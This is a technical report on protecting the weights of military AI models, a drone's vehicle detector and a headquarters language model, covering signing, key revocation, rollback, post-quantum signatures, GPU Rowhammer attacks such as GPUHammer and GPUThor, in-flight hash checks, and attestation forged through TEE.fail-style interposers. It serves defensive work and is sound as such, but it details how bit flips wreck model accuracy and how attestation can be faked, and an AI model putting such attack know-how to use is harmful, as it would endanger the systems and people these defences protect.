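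The paper's other figures also raise doubts. It estimates that hashing 100 GB on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. Elsewhere it estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 GB, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. The millisecond claim cannot include moving the model to the GPU. At the paper's connection speed of 32 GB a second, each gigabyte takes 31 ms to transfer, and the language model would take 4.4 seconds.

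One of the paper's code listings shows that fast hashing does not guarantee a sound check. The program marks the file as verified after hashing it, without comparing the hash with an expected value. It checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys, and then opens the file again to load it. The listing may be a simplified sketch, but a program built that way would accept an altered file whenever the keys were missing. An attacker could also swap the file between the two reads. A safer program hashes the same copy that it loads, although someone could still change the weights in memory afterwards.

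### Stolen keys, missed revocations and old versions

Anyone who steals the private key can sign any file. Storing the key in a hardware device, which model-signing supports, prevents a thief from copying it, but someone who takes over the signing computer can still use the device to sign files. Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave little to steal after a signing session, but attackers can target the login account instead.

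Owners can detect this kind of theft by monitoring the Sigstore log for signatures under their identity that they did not make, as Sigstore advises. By the time they notice one, somebody may already have loaded the model. The second signature suggested earlier against insiders would also help, because a thief would need more than one stolen key or account.

After discovering that a signing key was stolen, the owner revokes it by telling recipients to stop trusting it. An offline drone does not receive this message and will keep accepting files the thief signs. Ground crew can load the latest list of revoked keys before each flight. The military can also give its signing keys certificates that expire after, say, a week, and set drones to load a model only if the certificate is current. A drone would then stop accepting a stolen key within a week, even if it never received the revocation.

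A shorter validity period for the certificate gives the thief less time, but a unit that has been out of contact for longer than that period cannot load even a genuine model. The drone also needs a clock that an attacker cannot turn back. It should check the date only when it loads the model, so that a certificate expiring mid-flight does not stop the detector.

Revoking a stolen key also removes trust from every legitimate model signed with it. If a reliable log records when each signature was made, the owner can reject only the signatures made after the theft. Without the log, the thief could backdate a signature.

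A rollback attack replaces a model with an older signed version, so it does not require a stolen key. Suppose version 11 of the detector misses vehicles under a certain camouflage net, and version 12 fixes the fault. An attacker who can write to the drone's storage can reinstall version 11, which will pass the OMS check because its original signature is still valid.

The usual defense is a hardware counter that can only go up. When the crew installs version 12, the drone sets its counter to 12 and from then on refuses any lower version. The supplier has to sign the version number along with the weights, or the attacker could relabel the old model. When OMS came out in June 2025, its field for custom information was not yet supported, but a supplier could put the number in an ordinary file that the manifest covers. If version 12 turns out to be worse, the military can sign the old weights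 again as version 13.

### Converted models

Quantising a model or converting it to another file format invalidates its signature. Quantising the detector's weights from 4 bytes each to 1 shrinks its file from 100 MB to 25 MB, and quantising the language model's weights to 4 bits each shrinks that file from 140 GB to 35 GB.

Whoever converts the model should therefore sign the new file, along with a record of the original file's digest, the conversion program and its settings. A second team can then repeat the conversion and compare digests, which takes far less computation than repeating the training run. This check works only if the program gives identical output each time, so the military should test that before relying on it. The military should also test the converted model's behaviour, because storing weights less precisely can change its answers.

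Sentry can produce a digest for each layer, so an auditor can confirm that further training changed only the intended layers. Per-layer digests do not help with a conversion that rewrites every weight. Engineers also distribute some changes as adapters, small sets of extra weights that the software combines with a base model. A single signed manifest covering both the adapter and the base prevents an attacker from pairing a genuine adapter with the wrong genuine base, which signing each separately would not.

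*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common framework that would cover signing weights, verifying quantised models and later stages up to signing individual outputs. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and its first version expired on 2 October 2026. For now, each organisation has to decide how to link a converted model to its original.

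### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Sentry uses elliptic-curve signatures, which are vulnerable to a large quantum computer. Anyone with such a computer could calculate the private key from the public key and sign any model. None is publicly known to exist, so the danger is mainly to equipment that will stay in service for many years.

*AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) calls this danger "harvest-now, forge-later", meaning that an adversary collects signed models today and forges signatures once the technology arrives. The worry is reasonable, but the attack would be easier than the name suggests. The adversary needs only the public key, not a collection of signed models, and he can take the key from one captured drone. The danger lasts as long as the fleet accepts the old key.

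Digests resist quantum attack much better than these signatures do. No known quantum method offers a practical way to build a second file with a given SHA-256 digest, so a securely stored list of approved digests would remain useful even after the signatures on it could be forged.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets the rules for national security systems, which include classified networks and weapons. Its current list of approved algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), requires ML-DSA-87 for signatures in general. ML-DSA-87 is the highest-strength version of ML-DSA, one of the government's two quantum-resistant signature standards from 2024. *AI Supply Chain Security* points out that CNSA 2.0 does not include the other, SLH-DSA. For hashing, CNSA 2.0 requires SHA-384 or SHA-512, so a manifest of SHA-256 digests would not comply.

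For signing software and firmware, CNSA 2.0 also allows two older schemes, LMS and XMSS. Each of their keys contains a fixed supply of one-time keys, and the signer must never use the same one twice. Restoring the signing computer from a backup could make it reuse a one-time key, which could let an attacker forge signatures. ML-DSA does not have this problem, which makes it the easier choice for a team that releases models often.

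When the NSA announced the suite in September 2022, it asked makers of software and firmware to support and prefer the new signatures by 2025 and to use them exclusively by 2030. It later required new equipment for national security systems to comply from 1 January 2027, barring exceptions. The timetable does not list model weights separately, so a programme that treats them as software would face the 2030 deadline.

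The new signatures add little data or delay when used on a weights file. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes and its public key is 2,592 bytes, while an elliptic-curve signature and key of the strength the NSA previously required are about 100 bytes each. The difference is negligible next to a 100 MB weights file. Checking an ML-DSA-87 signature takes well under a millisecond on a desktop processor, so hashing the weights still accounts for nearly all the delay. The size matters more for short messages. The signature on a revocation notice would take 3.9 seconds to send over a 9,600 bit-per-second radio link, instead of 0.08 seconds.

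Old equipment is likely to cost more to replace, particularly chips with an elliptic-curve check fixed in hardware. The signing tools also need updating. Version 1.1.1 of model-signing requires keys held in hardware devices to be elliptic-curve keys, and Sharif's 2026 draft also uses elliptic curves.

During the changeover, a supplier can attach one signature of each kind, and new drones can check both and reject the model if either is invalid. An attacker would then have to break both schemes. Older drones that can check only the elliptic-curve signature would still load the model, but they would remain vulnerable to forged signatures until someone replaced the chip.

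## Weights changed in memory after the check: GPUHammer

When a drone verifies its detector before take-off, it checks only the stored file at that moment. It then copies the weights into memory and uses them on 36,000 frames during a 20-minute flight, normally without checking them again. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. If something alters a weight in memory one minute after take-off, the signature on the stored file stays valid, and the drone flies the remaining 19 minutes with a model that nobody approved.

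*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* claims that its GPU hashing eliminates this gap. It does remove the opportunity to tamper with the weights during a transfer from main memory to the GPU after the check, but it does not stop them from changing while the model is running.

### Why one flipped bit can be enough

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. Reading one row repeatedly makes charge leak in the neighbouring rows. If a cell's charge changes enough before the chip next refreshes it, the bit flips. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer. An attacker can exploit it by reading only his own data, so the rules that keep programs out of each other's memory do not stop him.

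Most flipped bits do a model little harm. A common 16-bit format gives each weight one sign bit, five exponent bits that set its scale, and ten mantissa bits that hold its digits. It stores 0.5 as 1.0 × 2⁻¹, and a flip changes that weight as follows:

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

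The last flip adds 16 to the exponent, so 2⁻¹ becomes 2¹⁵. The model multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the products, and one product 65,536 times too large outweighs the rest of the sum. In the 32-bit format of the drone's detector, the same flip adds 128 to the exponent and turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives a result of 3.1 × 10³⁸ for a 32-bit weight of 1.5, but under the format's rules that flip produces "not a number", an error value that spreads to every sum it enters.

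Weights stored as 8-bit integers have no exponent, so one flip can move a weight by only about half its range. An attacker who knows the weights can still search for the most damaging bits. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an attack that cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 bits. Another attack took an 8-bit version of the language model Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to zero with three flips. *SBFA* (2025) claims that one well-chosen flip can break a large language model, whether its weights are integers or floating-point numbers.

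An enemy who captures a drone can use its weights to find such bits. Flipping them on another drone is harder, because Rowhammer works only on weak memory cells, whose positions differ from chip to chip.

### The GPUHammer experiment

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, reported the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of memory. They searched four sections of the memory and found eight bits they could flip. They then tried four of those flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. To measure accuracy they used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One of the flips had these effects:

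| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so the models had become useless. These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, each with a different weight placed on the weak bit. All 50 attempts took about half an hour, and on average the first eight were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

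The flip in the table hit the highest exponent bit. A second flip to that bit did as much damage, while the two that hit mantissa bits never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The researchers also tested 32-bit models, but the damage was limited because none of their flips hit the highest exponent bit. The drone's 32-bit detector would probably have kept working on this particular card.

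The attack depended on several conditions:

- The attacker could run programs on the card that held the victim's model, as customers who share a cloud GPU can. He did not need administrator rights.
- The card's error-correcting memory was off.
- The victim's software reused freed memory immediately, which let the attacker influence where the weights went.

The same methods produced no flips on an A100 data-centre card or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU. The attack was also crude, because it ruined the whole classifier rather than making it, for example, overlook one kind of vehicle.

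### Two stronger attacks in 2026

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used bit flips on an A6000 to gain control of all the card's memory. They changed a single instruction in an NVIDIA mathematics library used by the same five classifiers, and accuracy again fell to about 0.1%, although the weights were unchanged. Running time changed by less than 7%, so a user would be unlikely to notice the attack from the speed.

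Re-hashing the weights would not have detected this attack. The code in GPU memory needs its own check, but ordinary users of these cards cannot read it. A simpler precaution is to have the drone occasionally run the detector on a stored photograph in which the vehicles are already labelled. Doing this every 300 frames would take up one frame in ten seconds of flight. The test would reveal a collapse in accuracy whether the cause was in the weights, the code or the chip, but it would probably miss a change that affected only a few inputs.

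GPUBreach also required error correction to be off. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame that limit in *GPUThor*. With error correction off, they produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the original GPUHammer work, and about 378,000 on an A5000.

At the A6000's rate, a 100 MB detector would occupy memory containing about 11,000 weak bits. If their positions are random, around 360 of them would hold the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. The 32-bit models in the GPUHammer experiment therefore seem to have fared well by chance. However, GPUThor produced no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards the researchers tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM memory. HBM is common in data centres, so the headquarters server may be less exposed than a workstation.

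### What error-correcting memory costs

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that the hardware uses to find and repair errors in the data. On the A6000, one extra byte seems to protect each 16 bytes of data. That byte lets the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect two. If three bits flip, the hardware may "correct" the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

With ECC off, GPUThor found 387 places across four types of card where two bits flipped in the same 16 bytes, and two places where three did. With ECC on, its attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000. Each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. An error that ECC detects could therefore still end a drone's mission.

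With ECC on, the researchers also took control of the host computer after about four days of preparation. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this worked on all four types of card, but in the paper only the A6000 had ECC on. The researchers rented the other cards from a cloud provider that did not let them enable it.

ECC still stops the easier attacks. In the GPUHammer tests, Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used 6.5% of the card's memory. If the detector needs 30 ms per frame, ECC would add 0.9 to 3 ms, which at worst would use up the 33 ms allowance. At the headquarters, a 10% slowdown would add one second to a ten-second summary.

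Many small drones may not be able to use ECC. Sims reports in *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* that NVIDIA advised enabling ECC in 2025 on products including its Jetson line of small embedded computers. But within the Jetson Orin family, only the AGX Orin Industrial module supports ECC for main memory, according to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, *ECC on Jetson Orin Nano*. That module draws 15 to 75 watts and runs at lower speeds than the standard version, according to CNX Software's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin Industrial offers ECC memory, extended temperature range*. A programme therefore has to decide whether it needs ECC before choosing the drone's computer.

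NVIDIA updated its guidance on 21 August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a research computing network, NVIDIA now advises users not to treat ECC as a complete defence, to turn on the IOMMU (hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory the card can reach), and to review who shares each card. The IOMMU helps protect the host but not weights stored on the card.

NVIDIA also recommends monitoring memory errors, since a sudden rise may indicate an attack. Lin and colleagues warn that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that the hardware does not report errors it has wrongly corrected. They expect a full fix to require stronger hardware, such as memory that counts how often each row is read.

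### Checking the weights during flight

The drone can also check the weights again as it flies. A full hash takes too long to fit in one frame, so the drone spreads the work over many. Before take-off, the military divides the weights into 100 blocks of 1 MB and signs a list of their digests. In flight, the drone hashes one block per frame and compares the result with the list. At the assumed 1 GB a second, this adds 1 ms to each frame and covers the whole model in 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

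If a weight changes just after the drone has checked its block, the change can go unnoticed for 3.3 seconds. On average it will last half as long. Smaller blocks reduce the cost per frame but lengthen the delay:

| Share of the weights checked per frame | Added time per frame | Longest delay before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 2.5 ms | 1.3 s |
| 1/100 | 1 ms | 3.3 s |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1 ms | 33 s |

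A detector that already takes 30 ms would have just enough time for the hashing in the first row, provided ECC was not also slowing it down. If hashing ran at about 0.33 GB a second, the slowest rate reported earlier for an ordinary processor, each entry in the middle column would be three times as large. Quantising the detector to 8-bit weights would cut the hashing work to a quarter and limit the damage from any one bit flip.

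Some uses of the detector allow time for a full check. Before recommending a strike, for example, the drone could take 3.3 seconds to check every block once. This would reveal any change that was present when the drone processed the frame and is still there. An attacker who can write to memory at will could restore the correct weights before the check reaches them. Checking the blocks in a new random order on each pass makes that harder, but it almost doubles the longest possible time between checks of the same block, from 3.3 to 6.6 seconds.

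The drone has to hash the copy of the weights that the detector is using, because a clean second copy elsewhere in memory doesn't show that the one in use is unchanged. It must also protect the list of digests and the program that compares them, because anyone with the full memory access achieved in GPUBreach might be able to change those too. When a block fails the check, the drone can reload it from the signed file and discard the detections made since that block last passed.

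RADAR and HASHTAG, both from 2021, are meant to make such checks faster. RADAR divides the weights into groups and computes a short checksum for each, which takes much less computation than a cryptographic hash. An attacker could keep a simple sum unchanged by raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount, so RADAR uses a secret key to make such cancellations harder. HASHTAG checks only the layers where flipped bits do the most damage. If those layers held 2% of the detector's weights, the drone could hash them in 2 ms on every frame. That would catch a change to those layers within one frame, but the other 98% of the weights would need a slower check.

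Hashing the headquarters' language model can take minutes on an ordinary processor. Nobody has published Sentry's GPU speed on a model of this size, but if its apparent speed on GPT2-XL carried over, a full check would take under two seconds, and the server could run one after each summary.

### Devices that run no outside code

Rowhammer requires a program running on the device to read memory in a pattern that corrupts it. A drone's camera supplies only images, so an enemy cannot start the attack by putting something in front of the camera. If the drone runs only software that the military has signed, the enemy must first get the program into a signed release. Someone who can do that may be able to alter the weights directly, without Rowhammer.

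The attack adds more danger when a device runs code that its owner only partly trusts. For example, a drone might run a contractor's navigation program on the same chip as the detector but deny it access to the detector's memory. Rowhammer could get around that restriction. A headquarters server faces a similar risk if analysts run their own scripts on it or an AI agent executes code there. The Next Web points out that even an unshared GPU is exposed when it runs a downloaded model or software package. Giving the language model its own card would remove most of the risk, as would confidential computing, which reserves the whole card for one protected virtual machine.

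Radiation and failing components also flip bits, even when every program on the device is trustworthy. ECC corrects the most common case, a single flipped bit. Without ECC, one in 32 random flips in the detector's weights would hit a weight's highest exponent bit. The GPUHammer paper cites earlier simulations in which flipping that bit seriously damaged the model for almost half of its weights. These figures suggest that about one in 64 random flips would seriously harm the detector.

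*Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested random bit flips on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. In 26 of 500 trials, the model's ability to predict text collapsed. Each trial flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits, or roughly 200,000 bits for a model of this size. A drone would normally experience far fewer flips in one flight, so the result gives little idea of how often radiation would cause a failure. But when the researchers examined some of the collapses, they found individual flips that could each cause a collapse alone.

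Re-hashing catches a persistent accidental change just as well as a deliberate one, but a failed check does not show the cause. Maintenance records can help identify it. If the same memory address keeps failing on one drone, the chip is probably faulty. If there is a sudden burst of failures after a software update, the military should investigate the update.

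## Hardware attestation of the running model: NVIDIA confidential computing and TEE.fail

Hashing the weights again in memory helps only if the hashing program is genuine. Remote attestation lets someone at another site check both the program and the weights. If the digests in the attestation report do not match the approved ones, that person can withhold something the machine needs, such as the model's decryption key.

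All of this depends on the secret key that a chip in the machine uses to sign the report. In 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks on the hardware that protects such keys. Each attack required someone to open the server, but the equipment cost less than $1,000.

### One attestation at the headquarters

Suppose the headquarters server stores its 140 GB language model in encrypted form. In Birkholz and colleagues' terms, the server is the attester, a computer in a separate security office is the verifier, and a key server that holds the decryption key is the relying party. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, certifies to the verifier that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip, and a reference value provider gives the verifier a list of the approved digests.

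The model runs in a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory and isolates it from the server's own operating system and administrators. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. A language model does most of its work on a GPU, so the server also needs a card with NVIDIA's confidential mode, which extends the protection to the GPU. Loading the model then takes seven steps:

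1. The processor records the digest of the first program in the virtual machine. That program records the digest of the next, and so on up to a small loader.
2. The loader computes the digest of the encrypted weights file and records that as well.
3. The key server sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The loader makes a temporary pair of keys. The processor signs a report containing the recorded digests, the random number and the temporary public key.
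5. The GPU signs a report of its own, which covers its firmware and whether confidential mode is on.
6. The verifier checks the signatures and the random number, then compares the digests with the reference values.
7. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only this loader can read it.

If somebody has altered the loader or swapped the weights file, the server never receives the key. Birkholz and colleagues give an example of this kind of key release, although the manufacturer in it mainly wants to stop customers from seeing its model. A military would want that secrecy too, since a thief who takes the disk gets only encrypted weights.

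The arrangement also gives the server a new way to fail. If an attack cuts both the power and the connection to the key server, the headquarters cannot reload its model when the power returns. A second key server in the same building would help. A firmware update can cause the same problem because it changes the digests, so the security office has to approve the new values before anyone installs it.

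The random number proves only that the processor signed the report recently. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine may have taken the measurements long before then. For example, a server that hashed its weights at start-up a month ago will include that same hash in a newly signed report.

### Getting the weights into the report

A standard installation omits step 2. By default, the processor's report covers firmware and software but not the weights, which the server loads from disk later. The GPU's report does not cover the contents of the GPU's memory either. A server could therefore pass a standard attestation while running any model.

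TDX provides registers that a program can add to but cannot overwrite. When the loader adds a digest *d*, the processor replaces the register's old value with a new one:

*R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old) ‖ *d*)

Here *H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. If the loader adds the digest of the settings file and then that of the weights, the final value depends on both digests and their order. An intruder who has loaded the wrong weights cannot correct the register by adding more entries, because finding one that produces the approved value is computationally infeasible.

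SEV-SNP has no such registers, but both technologies leave 64 bytes of each report for software to fill. The loader can use that space for a single digest of the random number, the temporary public key and the weights' digest.

With either method, the processor signs whatever digest the loader supplies. A malicious loader could hash the approved file, load a different one and still obtain a valid report. The verifier therefore has to check the loader's digest too. An engineer must also have reviewed the loader's code beforehand, which is feasible for a program of a few thousand lines.

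*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes tying the result of its GPU hashing to the TDX report. It lists this hardware attestation as a future capability that needs TDX Connect, Intel's extension for linking a protected virtual machine directly to a GPU.

### Attestation on the drone

A drone's small computer is unlikely to have TDX, SEV-SNP or a data-centre GPU, but it might have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements in registers like those above and signs them. Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM does not take measurements itself, so another component has to supply them. An attacker who controls the first program that runs can send the TPM the approved digests and then start any software, so the first program should be in read-only memory.

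The TPM can also replace the key server when the drone has no radio link. Before deployment, the military locks the detector's decryption key inside the TPM, which releases it only if the registers hold the approved values. The drone can then restart under jamming, but an enemy who captures the drone and switches it on without altering it will also start the approved software, and the TPM will release the key.

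A TPM does not protect the weights once they are in memory. Arm's TrustZone, which many embedded processors include, can help. It divides the processor into a normal side, which runs the operating system and usually the detector, and a secure side for a few small trusted programs. The secure side could hold the attestation key and run the rolling check of the weights described earlier, so that an intruder on the normal side could not disable the check. TrustZone does not by itself encrypt memory, so it offers little protection against someone who attaches a probe to the drone's memory chips.

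Arm's newer design, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), provides protected virtual machines. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, compare its threat model with those of TDX and SEV. They list whether CCA protects against replayed memory, or against someone chilling memory chips to preserve and read their contents, as dependent on the implementation. A buyer would have to ask the chip's maker whether it includes these protections.

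Birkholz and colleagues also describe a watchdog, a timer that restarts a device unless it regularly receives fresh proof that the device's software is healthy. This would suit the headquarters server, where malware might try to block an update by preventing a restart. On a drone, it would let an enemy restart the computer in mid-flight by jamming the radio.

### What confidential mode costs in time

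Encrypting memory slows the processor somewhat. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) cites work by Chrapek and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models inside TDX and inside SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The overhead was less than 10% for models such as Llama 2. But TDX and SGX cover only the processor and its memory, and a GPU adds a different overhead.

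Most of that slowdown comes from moving data. The first versions of TDX treat every device as untrusted, so the GPU cannot read a protected virtual machine's memory directly. Slides from Intel (2024) show that the virtual machine instead encrypts the data and copies it to a staging buffer in ordinary memory, and the device copies it from there and decrypts it. Data going the other way takes the same route. Once the data is on the card, the GPU can calculate at close to its normal speed.

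A rough calculation shows when this matters. Assume that the connection to the GPU carries 32 GB a second, and that encrypting and copying reduce this to 4 GB a second:

| Data sent to the GPU | Size | Direct | Through the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's weights, once per restart | 140 GB | 4.4 s | 35 s |
| One colour video frame, 1920 × 1080 | 6.2 MB | 0.2 ms | 1.6 ms |
| The text of one long document | 30 KB | 0.001 ms | 0.008 ms |

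At the headquarters, nearly all of this delay would occur during loading. A ground station running the detector on incoming video would have a 1.6 ms delay on every frame, which is acceptable unless the detector already needs almost all of its 33 ms.

Each exchange between processor and GPU also adds a delay that doesn't depend on how much data it carries. Suppose confidential mode adds 0.1 ms for each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model generates. To generate one token, the GPU must read all the model's weights from its own memory. At an assumed 7,000 GB a second, this takes 2 ms for a 14 GB model and 20 ms for the 140 GB model. The extra 0.1 ms therefore adds 5% for the small model and 0.5% for the large one. Handling several requests in one batch reduces the percentage further, because each step involves more calculation but about the same delay. If batching stretched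 the small model's step to 4 ms, the overhead would fall to 2.5%.

The large model loses this advantage if it does not fit in GPU memory. If 20 GB of its weights stay in main memory, they have to cross to the GPU for every token. For a 300-token summary, the transfers would take about 3 minutes over the direct connection and 25 minutes through the buffer. The headquarters should therefore buy enough GPU memory for the whole model before turning on confidential mode.

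The times also depend on the hardware generation, because both the processor and the GPU have to support TDX Connect. This feature is meant to let a protected virtual machine accept a GPU as trusted and exchange data with it directly, which would bring the times closer to those in the "Direct" column. The figures here are based on assumed speeds, so a military should time its own model with confidential mode on and off.

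### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

All three 2025 attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, but an interposer can still observe or redirect the encrypted traffic.

| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Processors | Memory type | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Ability to read and change protected memory | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon with SGX; AMD with SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 |
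| WireTap | Intel SGX attestation key | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon | DDR4 | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel key behind SGX and TDX attestation; a program's signing key on AMD | Intel 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 EPYC | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |

Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Its interposer behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or put old data back without breaking the encryption. Battering RAM is the most direct of the three threats to a deployed model, because someone who can write to protected memory might be able to alter the loader or the weights after a successful attestation.

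The other two attacks only observe the traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the observed traffic to extract the key that signs SGX attestations. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, reports the first such attack on DDR5, the current type of server memory. They built their interposer setup for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

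Both attacks exploit a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. With a given key, the same 16 bytes at the same address always produce the same encrypted result. An observer who sees a result repeat knows that the data is the same, and can work out secrets from enough such matches without decrypting anything. TEE.fail recovered an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation.

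Earlier versions of SGX used stronger encryption that avoided these repetitions, but they protected only a small amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this encryption to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. The headquarters model alone is more than 250 times the old limit. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a warning that the stronger encryption would seriously slow a modern server, so restoring it would probably require accepting the slowdown or designing new hardware.

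### What a stolen key can sign

Chuang and colleagues could use the key from TEE.fail to sign any SGX or TDX report, even if they were not using the protection it described. The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so a verifier would have no reason to suspect it.

A forger could copy the approved digests from a genuine report and sign a new report containing the key server's latest random number. The new report would list the approved firmware, loader and weights, but the machine might be running a different model in ordinary memory, where its operator could read every prompt. A forger with network access to the key server could also obtain the decryption key and copy the military's real model.

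TEE.fail gets past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU. The researchers presented a genuine report from a card in another computer as their own, then ran GPU work without protection, including in a program that gives users access to a language model. Normally, approved software in the virtual machine confirms that the card in the report is the card it is using. An attacker who can forge the processor's report no longer has to run that software.

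The forger can do this without entering the headquarters. He can buy a server with the same type of processor, extract its key at home and pass the server off as the military's machine. This works if the verifier accepts every genuine Intel chip. The key keeps working after he removes the interposer, until Intel revokes it or the verifier stops accepting that chip.

A report forged using TEE.fail does not alter the model on an honest server or help anyone forge the supplier's signature on the weights file. On AMD chips, Chuang and colleagues report extracting a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, not AMD's own attestation key. For Intel's chips, however, any statement that rests only on a valid attestation is now doubtful if the operator could have opened the machine, including a signed statement that a particular model produced a particular summary. Cryptographic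 proofs of a model's output do not depend on a chip's secret, but they require much more computation.

### The manufacturers' reply

The manufacturers answered that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel repeated its 2021 statement that its memory encryption does not cover physical attacks of this kind, and said it would not register WireTap or Battering RAM as a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the newer attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Wombatech (2025) reports that NVIDIA also excludes them.

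In a technical paper on its memory protection, Intel (2026) states what a buyer should expect against somebody with physical access:

| Protection | Encryption only | Encryption with integrity codes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps data secret | Partly | Partly |
| Detects altered data | No | Partly |
| Detects old data put back | No | No |

Schneier on Security objected that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to handle. The objection is fair for customers who bought the technology to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. Wombatech lists defence contractors among the users of these products. But Intel's exclusion of physical attacks was public, and a military aware of it can decide where to rely on attestation and where to guard the hardware.

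The exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable in the military's own data centre. An attacker has to open the server and install a board, called an interposer, next to its memory, and guards, locked racks and a rule that nobody works on a server alone make this hard. Attestation still protects against an intruder who takes over the operating system through the network, which guards cannot prevent. People with a reason to be in the data centre remain a danger. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and adds that the attack leaves no trace. Somebody could also install the interposer before delivery. The military should therefore inspect the memory modules on arrival, seal the case, and inspect them again after any repair or unexplained shutdown.

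Attestation is harder to rely on in a commercial cloud, because the company being checked controls the building and its guards don't protect the servers from the company itself. Attestation can still expose a careless administrator who loads the wrong version of the model. But if the military suspects the company of cheating, attestation cannot settle the dispute unless somebody independent controls access to the machines.

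For a captured drone, the exclusion removes the protection just when the military needs it, since no guard will be there to notice an added circuit board. TEE.fail attacked server processors, not TPMs or TrustZone chips, so its results do not show how long a particular drone would resist. But they do show that it is unwise to rely on laboratory equipment staying expensive, since the price of an interposer fell so far.

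The military should assume that an enemy who captures a drone will eventually extract its weights and key. If each drone has its own key, a time limit on the key can automatically cut off a lost drone. For example, if the base accepts a drone's key only until 30 minutes after its planned landing, an enemy who needs a week to extract the key can't use it to sign reports that the base will accept.

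### Fixes and anti-tamper measures

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes a chip's internal instructions, cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors. The researchers therefore expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Each measure now available solves part of the problem.

Integrity codes, which Intel offers on 5th Gen Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, attach a short check value to each 64 bytes of memory. According to Intel, they add protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. They also improve protection against Rowhammer in the server's main memory, but not in the GPU's. They do not prevent TEE.fail, because an observer can still collect repeated ciphertext. The processor stores the codes in space otherwise used for error correction, so it is less able to repair accidental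 errors.

Software can make its secrets harder to recognise by mixing in random values. Intel warns that doing this once only gives the attacker more work, because the same mixture still encrypts to the same result. Varying the data on every write works better but takes more memory. This could be practical for a signing key of a few dozen bytes, but the overhead would be large for 140 GB of weights.

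The most useful defence against forged reports is a list of approved machines. Chuang and colleagues describe services that now check whether a processor is in a known, secure location, or accept only specific processors. Intel says that owners can identify their own machines by the certificates they hold. A military can do this more easily than most customers because it keeps an inventory. If the key server accepts only the 12 processors in the headquarters, a forger can't use a key from a server bought elsewhere and has to reach one of those 12 machines. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the owner of many devices run its own endorser, which would certify only that owner's devices. The military could then add a new drone to the fleet without changing every verifier.

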